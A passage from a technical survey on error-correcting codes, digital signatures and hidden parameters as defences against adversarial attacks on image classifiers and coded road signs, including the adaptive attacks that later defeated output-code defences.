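Research on detecting attacks inside cars gives a sense of how low the false-positive rate has to be. *Network Anomaly Detection in Cars* (2021) studies the messages that a car's components send each other. It calculates that for a message sent ten times a second, a false-positive rate of only 0.001% means one false alarm every 2.8 hours of driving. A car reads far fewer signs than internal messages, so it can tolerate a higher rate per sign, but not one of several per cent.

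*A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) tested two such detectors for eight hours on ordinary traffic. One raised no false alarms and the other raised seven, or 0.02% of the intervals it assessed for control messages and 0.0009% of those for a video stream. According to the paper, even this is too many if alarms directly trigger warnings or countermeasures, and customers would not accept one false notification a month. It concludes that reducing false alarms matters more than catching every attack.

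A car that reads 50 coded signs a day reads about 1,500 a month, so the limit of one false warning a month corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.07%. The January rule for 1% noise would produce more than two false warnings a day. Even the rule with the fewest false alarms, at 0.5%, would produce about eight a month.

The car could send alerts to the road authority instead of showing them all to the driver, but someone would still have to deal with them. A million such cars read 50 million signs a day, so at a false-alert rate of 4.7% they would send the authority 2.35 million false alerts a day. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds the same mismatch in computer security, where detection techniques from research would generate 442,000 false alerts, compared with a reported workload of about 14 alerts an hour.

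### Combining several readings

The game treats each sign as if one car read it once. A real car takes many pictures as it approaches, and cars that pass the same sign can share their reports, which Sayin and colleagues compare to herd immunity. They do not calculate the effect, but their noise model allows a rough estimate.

Within one car, the simplest approach is to take three pictures and, for each symbol, accept the value that appears at least twice. If noise affects the pictures independently and each has a 10% symbol error rate, the combined error rate is at most 2.8%. For the seven-symbol code, the chance of losing an untouched sign then falls from 2.6% to 0.07%, and the chance of having to correct two errors falls from 12.4% to 1.4%. An attacker's changes are the same in every picture, so they remain while most of the noise disappears. Corrected errors are then much stronger evidence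 of tampering or damage.

Sharing reports between cars can achieve something similar, but only if the authority waits for enough of them. If it sent a crew after every alert, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% would make a visit 99% likely after 100 readings of an untouched sign. It could instead look at the share of cars that report the sign. Under the later version's rule at 10% noise, counting unreadable signs as reports, about 13 in 100 cars would report an untouched sign. About 88 in 100 would report a sign on which an attacker had changed three symbols, leaving the string two symbols away from a wrong codeword. If the authority acted only when at least half of 100 cars reported a sign, it would almost never confuse the two cases. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* recommends this kind of filtering and combining of reports, either in the car or in the cloud, before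 anyone acts on an alarm.

Both calculations assume that noise is independent from one reading to the next, but fog or low sun can affect every camera on the road at once, and mud stays on the sign. A sign with two muddy symbols would also get about 88 reports in 100, because its string is as far from its own codeword as the attacker's string is from the wrong codeword. The authority could conclude from the reports that the sign needs a visit, but not whether it is dirty or has been tampered with.

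## Proofs for networks reading coded inputs and for attackers without the key

The coded road sign needs a separate decoder. Anyone can also compute its codewords, so an attacker can replace one with another without causing extra alerts. Some later constructions use a network that can tolerate errors in coded data without a decoder. Others use a digital signature or a hidden parameter, which can stop attackers from producing valid inputs.

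### Networks that need no decoder

*CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) starts from a single neuron whose inputs are each +1 or −1. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the total reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. A coded neuron works the same way on a longer input, to which an encoder has added redundant bits.

The coded input can be damaged in two ways. An erasure removes a bit, which then adds nothing to the total. A flip reverses a bit, which changes the total by twice as much as an erasure does. A coded neuron is r-robust if, for every input, its output matches the original neuron's output on the undamaged input whenever the number of erasures plus twice the number of flips is at most r.

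The minimum distance of a coded neuron is the smallest gap between the total and the threshold over all encoded inputs, divided by the largest weight. If this distance is greater than r, the neuron is r-robust.

Raviv and colleagues define the coded classification problem for a whole set of neurons. The designer must find one encoder for all of them, and new weights for each, that make the minimum distance as large as possible relative to the length of the coded input. The trivial solution for a single neuron is to compute its output first and send it m times. This tolerates m − 1 erasures, but the encoder has already done the classifying. This works for a coded road sign because the authority that prints the sign knows its class. Nobody knows the class of a new photograph in advance, so its encoder has to be simpler than the classifier.

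Without redundancy, a neuron cannot tolerate even one erasure unless it always gives the same answer. Otherwise, some pair of inputs differs in only one bit but gets different answers, and if that bit is missing, the two inputs look the same.

### How one parity bit protects a neuron

CodNN's example is a neuron that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃, counting zero as positive. Raviv and colleagues add a parity bit r = x₁x₂x₃, and the coded neuron outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + r. The table groups the eight possible inputs by their value of x₁ + x₂ − x₃.

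| Original total | Number of inputs | Parity bit | Coded total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −3 | 1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The parity bit moves totals that were close to zero further away, but brings totals that were far from zero closer. For the input (1, −1, 1), the original total is −1. If x₂ is missing, the original neuron computes 1 − 1 = 0 and wrongly outputs +1, while the coded neuron computes −1 and is still right. But if an attacker flips x₂, the coded total becomes 0 and the output is wrong. This agrees with the general theory that a code with minimum distance 2 can fill in one erasure but cannot correct any errors.

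The proof for n inputs uses the same idea. If all weights are +1 or −1, the original total can only change in steps of two, and the designer can put the threshold midway between two possible totals, each 1 away from it. The parity bit changes sign at every step, so with the right weight it moves those two totals out to a distance of 2. It moves the next total on each side toward the threshold, but these start 3 away and so also end up at a distance of 2.

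Every neuron in a layer uses the same parity bit, and only the sign of its weight differs between neurons. One extra bit therefore protects the whole layer against any single erasure, whereas duplicating the inputs would take n extra bits. Adding a parity bit to each hidden layer can also cover one lost signal in that layer.

### The link to Fourier analysis

Every function of n inputs that are +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. The weights are the function's Fourier coefficients. For the example neuron, the sum is

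sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂x₃.

Raviv and colleagues' Fourier solution gives the neuron every possible parity as an input and uses the Fourier coefficients as weights. The total is then always +1 or −1, so the minimum distance is 1 divided by the largest coefficient other than the constant term. In the example, the minimum distance is 2, and the solution is the same as the single parity bit apart from three parities with zero weight.

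With more inputs, the two solutions differ. For a majority vote among five inputs, the largest Fourier coefficient is 3/8, so the Fourier solution has a distance of 8/3 and tolerates one flip. It needs 16 parities with non-zero weights, while using the parity code twice gives a distance of 4 with 12 bits. The full Fourier encoder has 2ⁿ − 1 outputs, more than a million for 20 inputs, and Raviv and colleagues call it impractical.

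### What the parity theorem covers

The theorem applies to neurons that output a sign and have weights of +1 or −1, which includes the neurons of binarized neural networks. Raviv and colleagues extend it to whole-number weights by repeating each input as many times as the absolute value of its weight. This covers every neuron that outputs a sign, because each has an equivalent with whole-number weights. However, the encoding then depends on the weights, so neurons with different weights can no longer share it. Many current networks use smoother functions instead of a sign, which Raviv and colleagues leave as an open problem.

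The number of errors covered is also small. Repeating the parity code ℓ times raises the distance to 2ℓ, which is enough for ℓ − 1 flips. For a black-and-white digit image with 784 pixels, that is less than one flip per 785 bits, or 0.13%, for any ℓ. The seven-symbol road sign can correct 29% of its symbols because its codewords are far apart, while CodNN has to accept every possible image, including pairs that differ in a single pixel.

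Raviv and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to a physical stop sign. This would be difficult with a parity bit, because the printed bit is fixed while the pixels in the camera image change with distance and light, and one changed pixel is enough to reverse the parity. The theorem is better suited to hardware faults, its other intended use. *DeepNcode* (2024) applies codes to a related problem, in which attackers flip bits in a network's stored weights. Most weight changes in these attacks take one or two flips, so DeepNcode uses codes that can detect at least two.

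### Signing each input

A code's minimum distance gives the same protection against every attacker, regardless of computing power. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) use digital signatures to study whether a classifier can be safer if it only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power.

A signer uses a secret signing key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the public verification key can check that the signature is valid for that message. An efficient attacker, whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key, has a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing a genuine signature.

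Garg and colleagues begin with any classifier h with ordinary error rate α that an attacker can fool by changing b bits. In their initial design, every input x comes with a signature σ. The new classifier outputs h(x) if the signature is valid. Otherwise it outputs the symbol ⋆ to report tampering. An attacker who changes x needs a new signature but cannot compute one.

This design does not fit the usual definition of a learning problem. A learner receives only labelled examples, so it would not have the verification key, and nobody without the signing key could generate more examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new pair of keys for each input and attach the verification key, vk, to the input. But an attacker could then create another pair of keys, sign an altered x, and replace the attached key. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues put the key in an error-correcting code, so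 a complete input is

(x, σ, Encode(vk)).

The key that protects x is encoded in n bits, and the decoder recovers it as long as no more than a fixed share e of those bits have changed.

The attacker wins by getting a wrong label for an altered input. An output of ⋆ counts as a success for the defender if the input was altered, but as an error if it was not. This scoring suits a system that can safely stop and ask for help. It does not count forcing the classifier to output ⋆ as an attack, although this is easy to do. Flipping one bit of x makes the signature invalid, and random noise can do the same because x has no error correction.

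### The gap between efficient and unbounded attackers

Suppose an efficient attacker changes at most e × n bits. The decoder then recovers the original verification key, and the classifier gives a label only if the signature is valid under that key. If x is unchanged, the label is wrong only when h was already wrong, which happens with probability α. If x has changed and the classifier still gives a label, the attacker has forged a signature, which happens with negligible probability. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most α plus a negligible amount.

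An attacker with unlimited computing power can succeed without the key by finding an altered x that fools h, then trying every signature until one passes. Replacing the signature changes at most ℓ(n) bits, where ℓ(n) is its length, so the attack needs at most b + ℓ(n) changes and succeeds at least as often as the original attack on h.

Garg and colleagues' Theorem 8 combines these two results. The number of changes the classifier withstands from efficient attackers grows in proportion to n. Against unbounded attackers, that number grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. The table illustrates the gap with an invented example in which the code corrects 10% of the key's bits, b is 10, and the signature has (log₂ n)² bits.

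| Bits in the encoded key, n | Changes withstood from efficient attackers | Changes that suffice for unbounded attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (1,024) | 102 | 110 |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 104,857 | 410 |
| 2³⁰ (about 1 billion) | 107,374,182 | 910 |

In the middle row, a successful alteration exists, but an attacker might have to try 2⁴⁰⁰ signatures to find it, which nobody could do. Signatures this short require a stronger assumption than usual, namely that some functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert.

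Garg and colleagues also apply the construction to problems for which no efficient learner can find a classifier that resists unbounded attackers. Any efficiently learned classifier for the signed version is also vulnerable to unbounded attackers, but the signature-checking classifier resists efficient ones. The gap is therefore not just a result of choosing a poor classifier h.

Some systems cannot refuse to answer, and Garg and colleagues give traffic-sign recognition as an example. For such systems they build a two-label task in which each input carries n copies of a string. The label is 1 if the string is a valid signature and 0 otherwise, and the classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker must therefore spoil all n copies to change a 1 to a 0, or forge a signature to change a 0 to a 1. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one copy with at most ℓ(n) changes,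 which makes the classifier wrong on every input labelled 0, or half of all inputs.

This version cannot protect an existing image classifier, because the signature itself determines the label. It also tolerates changes to a smaller fraction of the input, which now contains n signatures. With 400-bit signatures and a code that corrects errors in up to 10% of its bits, the limit is about 0.025% of all input bits.

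Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones, and there is an efficient way to generate examples, then some problems whose solutions are easy to check must be hard to solve on average. A successful alteration is easy to check, since it only has to be small and fool the classifier. If all problems of this kind were easy to solve on average, efficient attackers would find alterations about as often as unbounded ones.

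Limiting attackers' computing power does not always stop them. Garg and colleagues cite Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who studied inputs whose parts are statistically independent. They showed that when changes are measured by Hamming distance, an efficient attacker can succeed by changing a share of the input that shrinks towards zero as the input grows. The result does not apply to signed inputs, because the signature depends on x. It is still an open question whether limits on attackers' computing power can help protect natural images.

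### Later work on attackers with limited resources

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, let the attacker submit any input, with no limit on changes. The defender may flag suspicious inputs, and both sides have limited computing resources. They prove that for every classification task that is easy enough to learn, at least one of two things exists. One is an attack that uses resources of about S and fools every defender with far fewer than √S, without those defenders being able to tell its inputs from natural ones. The other is a defence that uses resources of about S and withstands every attacker with far fewer than √S.

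The proof treats attackers and defenders as players in a zero-sum game. If the value of the game favours the attacker, a random mixture of a few attackers fools all the small defenders, and if it favours the defender, a mixture of defenders provides the defence. But the guarantee can be weak. For one choice of constants, it ensures only that the model errs on at most 25% of the attacker's inputs or that the rates of flagging attacks and natural inputs differ by at least 0.005 percentage points.

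Gluch and colleagues also show that cryptography can help the attacker. In one of their tasks, each natural input contains its correct label, a single bit, in both plain and encrypted form. The attacker creates an input with one random bit encrypted and another in plain form. The encrypted bit determines the correct label, so a defender who cannot decrypt it is wrong about half the time and cannot tell that the input is unusual.

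An ordinary signature becomes invalid after any change to the message. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, construct signatures that remain valid when the message changes in a few positions (a small Hamming distance). An efficient attacker cannot forge such a signature for a message far from every signed one. They combine an ordinary signature with a special hash, a short summary that reveals whether two strings are close.

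Lin and colleagues designed these signatures for marking text from language models. The signatures alone would not protect an image classifier, because a slightly altered image would still pass the check and could still fool the classifier. A stronger version also recovers the original string, which a classifier could read instead of the altered one, as a road-sign reader does after error correction.

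### Hiding the parameters of a code

Jabari (2024), in *Countering adversarial perturbations in graphs using error correcting codes*, relies on hidden parameters instead of signatures. The scheme protects graphs, which are networks of vertices joined by edges, on their way from a sender to a classifier. An attacker may add or remove edges during transmission. The scheme works as follows:

1. The sender writes the graph as N bits, one for each pair of vertices, with a 1 if an edge joins them.
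2. The sender makes K copies and flips each bit in them with probability ν.
3. The attacker alters the copies.
4. The receiver takes a majority vote over the K copies of each bit. A tie counts as no edge.

Jabari assumes that the attacker sees the total number of bits, N × K, but does not know N, K or ν. The analysis also assumes that the attacker flips each bit independently with an unknown probability β below one half. The sender's noise and the attack together then flip a bit with probability

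μ = β(1 − ν) + (1 − β)ν.

If ν is also below one half, so is μ, and more copies make the vote more reliable. Jabari guarantees that for any share ρ of wrong bits and any failure probability η, some number of copies keeps the errors within ρ with probability at least 1 − η. A classifier that tolerates a share ρ of wrong edges will then give the same answer as it does for the original graph.

To estimate the reliability of the vote to within ε, the proof requires

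K² + 2K ≥ 32e⁴ × ln(2/η) / (ε²N),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. For N = 100, ε = 0.04 and η = 1%, this means 240 copies.

Jabari tested the scheme on 1,000 simulated random graphs for each setting. The attacker altered edges at random with probability 0.2 and removed all edges of the most central vertex. For N = 100 and ν = 0.1, 12 copies were enough to keep errors within 4%. For larger graphs in which a few vertices have very many edges, 10 copies kept errors within 5% in 99% of cases. N is the number of vertex pairs in the theory but the number of vertices in the description of the tests, so it is unclear how large the test graphs were.

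Small graphs were harder to repair because the attacker tended to remove the same edges from every copy, and a majority vote cannot restore an edge that is missing from most copies. For N = 50 and ν = 0.1, a group of graphs still had about 8% of their bits wrong no matter how many copies the sender used. Raising the noise level ν to 0.25 removed this group, because more noise hides the graph's structure and makes the attacker less likely to pick the same vertex in each copy.

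One result looks too good for the stated settings. With N = 1,000, ν = 0.01 and four copies, Jabari reports errors within 0.55% in 99% of cases. If the attacker flips each bit with probability 0.2, noise and attack together flip 20.6% of bits. By our calculation, a vote over four copies would leave about 6% of bits wrong, so the simulated attack was probably milder than the description suggests.

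Hiding N and K adds little protection. Suppose a graph has 10 vertices, so N is 45, and the sender transmits 12 copies, or 540 bits. An attacker who knows the method can try the few ways of dividing 540 bits into copies of a possible graph and see which one makes the copies agree most. With ν = 0.1, two copies of the same graph agree on 82% of their bits. If a fifth of the pairs of vertices have edges, unrelated bits agree about 62% of the time. Jabari's tests do not depend on this secrecy, because finding a graph's most central vertex requires knowing which bits belong to the graph.

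Once the parameters leak, the attacker can take the same majority vote as the receiver, recover the graph, and choose which edges to change. If the sender adds no noise, flipping six of the 540 bits is enough to delete any edge, and flipping seven is enough to add one. With sender noise, the attacker needs fewer flips on average, because some copies are already wrong. The only remaining guarantee is the distance of a 12-bit repetition code, which corrects up to five errors for each edge.

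A better secret would be a random rearrangement of all 540 bits that only the receiver can undo. Without sender noise, an attacker who flips 27 bits blindly would then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing any edge. The sender could also choose a new rearrangement for each graph, so a leak would affect only one transmission.

*SANAI* (2026) uses such a secret arrangement to protect a network's stored weights, with codewords that can each correct four errors. When neighbouring weights shared a codeword, an attack with 500 chosen flips put more than four errors in each of 29 codewords, and 27 in one of them. With a secret random grouping, the attacker can still choose which weights to hit but cannot concentrate the errors in one codeword.

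### Signed road signs and copied signs

Garg and colleagues' initial design suits road signs better than their final one. In the final design, anyone can create a pair of keys, so an attacker who replaces the whole pattern can also replace the key. With the initial design, a road authority could sign every pattern with a single secret key and give the verification key to all carmakers. An attacker who extracted the verification key from a car could not sign patterns with it, whereas extracting the secret of the scrambled code described earlier would compromise that code.

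The car would first correct errors in the pattern, then check the signature. An attacker without the signing key could not make a valid sign with a message the authority had never signed. The check would also catch nearly all decoding errors, because the wrong codeword would almost never contain a valid signature. The car could therefore use the code's full correction radius to correct for mud and camera noise without making deception easier. An attacker could still make the sign unreadable, but Sayin and colleagues assume in their game that this does not benefit the attacker.

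However, a signature does not prevent copying. An attacker can photograph the pattern on a motorway sign with a high speed limit, print it, and put it up outside a school. The message and signature are genuine, so a car reading the sign accepts the copy. Baker (2015) raised this problem in the mailing-list discussion *How to crypto secure speed limit signs* and called it a replay attack.

Radio messages between vehicles have the same problem because a legitimate user can replay a signed message, as *Simulating Malicious Attacks on VANETs for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2022) points out. In the system that *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) describes, cars broadcast their position, speed and heading up to ten times a second. Each message includes a location stamp, which together with the signature lets other cars detect a replay.

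Baker suggests including the sign's GPS coordinates in the signed message, so that the car can reject a sign whose coordinates do not match its own position. But the authority could no longer keep a stock of identical 55 mph signs. Baker estimates that the coordinates would have to be accurate to about 10 metres, so the crew might have to generate the signature and print the pattern on site. The car would also need to know its own position reliably, and an attacker who could fake GPS signals might make it accept a copied sign or reject a genuine one.

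Signing the location does not stop someone from reusing an old sign in the same place. If the authority lowers a limit from 80 to 50, a copy of the old sign still has a valid signature for that location. An expiry date would limit how long the copy works, but crews would have to replace permanent signs regularly, so expiry dates are more practical for roadworks. A sign could face the wrong way or stand beside a parallel road a few metres away, so the signed message should also include the road and direction of travel.

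In the patent *System and cryptographic hardening method for traffic signal verification*, a transmitter on an electronic sign holds a private key and signs the data it broadcasts. If the data included the current time, the car could reject old recordings, but a thief who extracted the key could sign new messages. In another patent, *System and Method for Detecting Traffic Pole Attacks for Vehicles*, the car also looks up which pole should be at its current position and compares this with the signed data it receives.

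Someone could still move a copy-resistant sign, so a message in the same mailing-list discussion, *How to crypto secure speed limit signs*, combines such signs with GPS and radio beacons. *Encrypted Transfer of Traffic Sign Information for Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* proposes invisible patches that carry encrypted hashes, and the car warns the driver if the patch does not match the sign. This would detect changes to the visible sign, but a copy of both sign and patch would still match unless the hash also covered the location.

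In *How to crypto secure speed limit signs*, Ashwood (2015) prefers to put speed limits in a digitally signed official map that cars update over their data connections. Cars could also use the map to detect that a sign had been removed, which they could not do with signatures on the signs alone. Baker objects that most countries' laws refer to posted signs, and that relying on coordinates alone would expose a whole country's roads to GPS spoofing.

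A signature also takes up much more space than the sign's class. Signatures are commonly 512 bits long, while the seven-symbol code uses 9 bits for the class. A location accurate to 10 metres anywhere on Earth needs about 43 bits. The signature, class and location therefore total about 564 bits, or 71 symbols of 8 bits each. To correct the same share of damaged symbols as the seven-symbol code, a Reed-Solomon code would need 167 symbols, or 1,336 bits. That is about 64 times the original 21 bits, so each bit would have about one sixty-fourth of the area on a sign of the same size.

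## Experiments with codes on class labels, and the attacks that tested them

Nobody can mark objects such as pedestrians in advance, so any code for them has to go inside the classifier. Error-correcting output codes (ECOC) apply the code to the class labels. Dietterich and Bakiri proposed them in the 1990s to make ordinary classification more accurate. From 2019, several groups tested whether these codes also protect neural networks against adversarial inputs.

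### A code matrix for four classes

The classes' codewords form the rows of a table, the code matrix. Each column divides the classes into two groups, and the designer trains one binary classifier per column to tell which group a picture belongs to. In this invented example, seven classifiers distinguish four road signs:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
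| Yield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No entry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Classifier 1 separates stop signs from everything else, while classifier 5 separates stop and yield signs from the other two. For a photograph of a stop sign, the correct output is 1111111. If classifier 3 makes a mistake, the output is 1101111. This differs from the codeword for "stop" in one position and from every other codeword in at least three, so the system still classifies the sign as "stop". Any two codewords differ in four positions, so the code always corrects one wrong bit.

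These seven columns are all the ways to divide four classes into two groups. For ten classes there are 511, so designers use only a small selection.

An ordinary ten-class network also fits this description. Its target for each class is a string with a single 1 and nine 0s, known as a one-hot code. Two such strings differ in only two positions, so the code corrects no errors. Longer codes can do much better. The Plotkin bound limits the minimum distance of M binary codewords of length N to

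d ≤ (N/2) × M/(M − 1), rounded down.

If ten classes are each given a 16-bit codeword, the two most similar codewords can differ in at most 8 bits. The rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions, reach that limit, so a code built from them can correct three wrong bits.

### Why distant codewords can have close inputs

ECOC as a defence is meant to force an attacker to change the picture more by making them flip more output bits, but the code guarantees only a minimum size for the change. Suppose all the classifiers are right about a picture, and consider the smallest change that would make each of them wrong. If the code corrects t errors, the attacker has to mislead at least t + 1 classifiers with a single altered picture, so the change must be at least as large as the (t + 1)th smallest of these individual changes. The code does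 nothing to make the individual changes large, so the guarantee offers little protection if every classifier fails after a tiny change.

As an extreme case, suppose the designer uses ten copies of each column of the four-sign matrix and its trained classifier. The codewords then have 70 bits, and any two differ in 40 of them, so the system corrects 19 errors instead of one. But all ten copies of a classifier fail on the same pictures, so the attacker needs the same change as before.

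Duplicates can be less obvious than this. Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, give an example with three classes in which one column is 1, 0, 0 and another is 0, 1, 1. The columns differ in every position, but both require a classifier to separate the first class from the other two, so a picture that fools one classifier will also fool the other.

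Even classifiers with different tasks can fail together if they share part of a network. To save computation, many designs use the same early layers for several output bits. These layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the classifiers receive only that list. An attacker who alters a stop sign so that its features match those of a speed-limit sign will flip every bit that distinguishes the two signs, no matter how many there are.

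Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, do give a reason to expect that distance between outputs helps. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. For small changes,

size of the output change ≤ ‖J‖ × size of the input change,

where ‖J‖ measures how strongly the outputs can respond. If ‖J‖ is about the same for every code, moving between codewords that are farther apart requires a larger change to the picture. Verma and Swami report that they observed similar values of ‖J‖ on several datasets.

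That condition fails when the bits respond together. If N output bits all react equally strongly to the same change in the picture, ‖J‖ grows in proportion to √N. The Euclidean distance between codewords in a Hadamard code also grows in proportion to √N, so the two effects cancel and a longer code gives no extra protection. If each bit instead reacts to a direction of change perpendicular to the others, ‖J‖ stays constant and a longer code does help, but quadrupling the number of bits only doubles the change an attacker needs.

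Verma and Swami write that correlated errors reduce the effective Hamming distance between codewords. They try to reduce the correlation by dividing the output bits among separate networks.

### The first results and the adaptive attack

Verma and Swami tested their networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR10. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The table gives each network's accuracy under a standard gradient attack.

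| Output code | Network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR10, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | Single, ordinary | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| 16-bit Hadamard | Single | 42.1% | 9.9% |
| One-hot | Bits divided among networks | 38.2% | 10.0% |
| 16-bit Hadamard | Bits divided among networks | 92.9% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit Hadamard | Bits divided among networks | 89.8% | 57.4% |
| One-hot | Single, adversarially trained | 92.5% | 47.0% |

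On CIFAR10, the longer code and the separate networks each helped little alone, but together they appeared to work better than adversarial training. The 32-bit version also classified more unaltered photographs correctly, 89.1% compared with 86.4% for the ordinary network. Verma and Swami used no adversarial training, so if the results were right, the gain came from the code and the way they divided it among networks.

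Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested this defence and twelve others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They were suspicious that the coded network still classified nearly 40% of digits correctly at ε = 0.5. A change of that size can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. The network can give that square only one answer, which is wrong for about nine digits in ten. Its true accuracy under attack is therefore at most about 10%, so an attack that leaves it at 40% is missing changes that cause errors.

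Verma and Swami had instead taken the same curve as evidence that the network was robust and not just masking its gradient, because accuracy fell steeply as ε grew. But a steep fall does not show this if the measured accuracy stays above the maximum possible under attack.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the program code, where a chain of numerically unstable operations after the output bits spoiled the gradient. When they attacked the network without those operations, its accuracy on CIFAR10 fell below 20% at ε = 0.031, which limits the change in each pixel to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A more thorough search, which tried each wrong class in turn from several starting points, brought accuracy below 5%, compared with the reported 57%.

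The same team also broke a related defence that assigns each class a fixed point in the output space and chooses the class whose point is nearest to the model's output. They describe it as similar to ECOC, although its targets are real-valued rather than binary. Their attack reduced its accuracy to below 0.5% at the same ε. Separating the classes' targets therefore failed in both designs.

### Choosing the wrong answer, with high confidence

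The attack by Tramèr and colleagues succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. An attacker may need a particular wrong answer, which is harder to produce, and a code might still prevent that. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, tested this by choosing a wrong class at random as the target for each of 300 pictures per dataset. Their own version of the defence had a separate branch for each output bit, but the branches shared their first six layers.

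Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR10, MNIST and 32 classes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of road-sign photographs. The road-sign classes had 32-bit codewords with a minimum distance of 16, and the classes in the other two datasets had 16-bit codewords with a minimum distance of 8. For comparison, they ran an established attack on an ordinary network with one-hot outputs. They report image changes in decibels, which are converted in the next table to a typical change per pixel (the root mean square) in brightness steps out of 255.

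| Dataset | Success against coded network | Typical change | Success against ordinary network | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 98.6% | 3.1 | 100% | 2.6 |
| GTSRB | 93.3% | 2.9 | 81.5% | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 72.3% | 19.5 | 78.0% | 13.9 |

Compared with one-hot outputs, the code increases the minimum distance between outputs fourfold on CIFAR10 and MNIST and eightfold on the road signs. The attacker's change to the picture grows by a factor of only 1.2 on CIFAR10, 1.4 on MNIST and 1.5 on the road signs. If each bit responded to an independent direction of change, the factors expected from the argument about ‖J‖ would be about 2 for the fourfold increase and 2.8 for the eightfold one. The comparison is only rough, because the two networks faced different attacks, which succeeded on different pictures.

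The ordinary network also resisted more attacks on MNIST digits than on CIFAR10, so the code alone may not explain the attacks' lower success rate on digits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST because of peculiarities of the dataset.

ECOC was also supposed to reveal attacks through low confidence. Verma and Swami scale each output to lie between −1 and 1, multiply it by the matching symbol of a class's codeword, written in −1s and 1s, and add up the products. The sum is largest for the codeword that the outputs resemble most. They then set negative sums to zero and give each class a probability in proportion to its sum. This rule leaves a wide region of outputs where the network is uncertain, whereas an ordinary network's confidence can switch from one class to another within a narrow band. Many of the altered pictures in their tests fell into the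 uncertain region.

An attacker can avoid the uncertain region by making slightly larger changes. On CIFAR10, Zhang and colleagues raised the average probability that the network gave to the attacker's chosen class from 54.6% to 99.3%. The network gave the correct class of unaltered pictures an average of 90.8%, so no confidence threshold can separate these altered pictures from genuine ones. The typical change rose from 3.0 to 4.3 brightness steps per pixel, and the attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 82.7%.

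This result also bears on whether a network would be safer if it rejected every picture whose output bits do not all match a codeword, a question Tramèr and colleagues leave open. Such a network would detect errors in its output but never correct them, like a sign reader that only detects errors. With ten rows of a 16-bit Hadamard matrix as codewords, a single wrong bit would usually push the probability below 90%. The successful pictures could average 99.3% only if nearly all of them matched the target codeword in every bit, so the strict rule would have stopped few of them.

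The coded networks kept one advantage, which was in handling random noise. When Verma and Swami gave their networks images of random pixels, the 16-bit divided network's confidence was below 90% for 99.9% of the CIFAR10-sized images, compared with only 40.4% for the ordinary network. Low confidence is the right response to meaningless images, but these images were not designed to fool the network.

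### Tests without access to the network

All these attacks assume that the attacker has the network itself. A black-box attacker has to work from the network's outputs or from pictures like those in its training set. A defence can do worse against this weaker attacker, because a network whose gradient is hidden may resist an attack that uses the gradient and still fail against one that does not.

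*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences this way, including Verma and Swami's. In the stronger test, the attacker had between 1% and 100% of the training data. The attacker showed these pictures to the defended network, recorded its answers, trained a copy on them, and altered pictures to fool the copy. Many of the altered pictures may also fool the original. In the weaker test, the attacker had the training data but no answers from the defended network.

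Mahmood and colleagues measured how many more altered pictures each defended network classified correctly than an undefended one. They left out adversarial training unless a defence required it, to measure what each defence contributed by itself. On CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, seven of the nine defences raised accuracy on altered pictures by less than 25 percentage points. This count covers all the defences tested, not output codes alone.

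Song and colleagues ran a smaller black-box test on 392 altered road-sign pictures that another team had designed against a different network. An ordinary network classified 48.2% of them correctly, and the coded network classified 79.6%. The other team had designed the pictures without using the coded network or its answers, so they represent an attacker who does not know what defence the car uses. Zhang and colleagues' 93.3% attack success rate on the same kind of sign shows how much that knowledge can matter, although they attacked a different coded network.

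### Codes designed to keep the classifiers different

If output codes fail because many bits are wrong at the same time, one response is to choose the columns of the code matrix as carefully as the rows. Song and colleagues search for a matrix whose rows are far apart and whose columns divide the classes in ways that share little information. They train all the binary classifiers together, with a term in the training objective meant to keep the classifiers different from one another.

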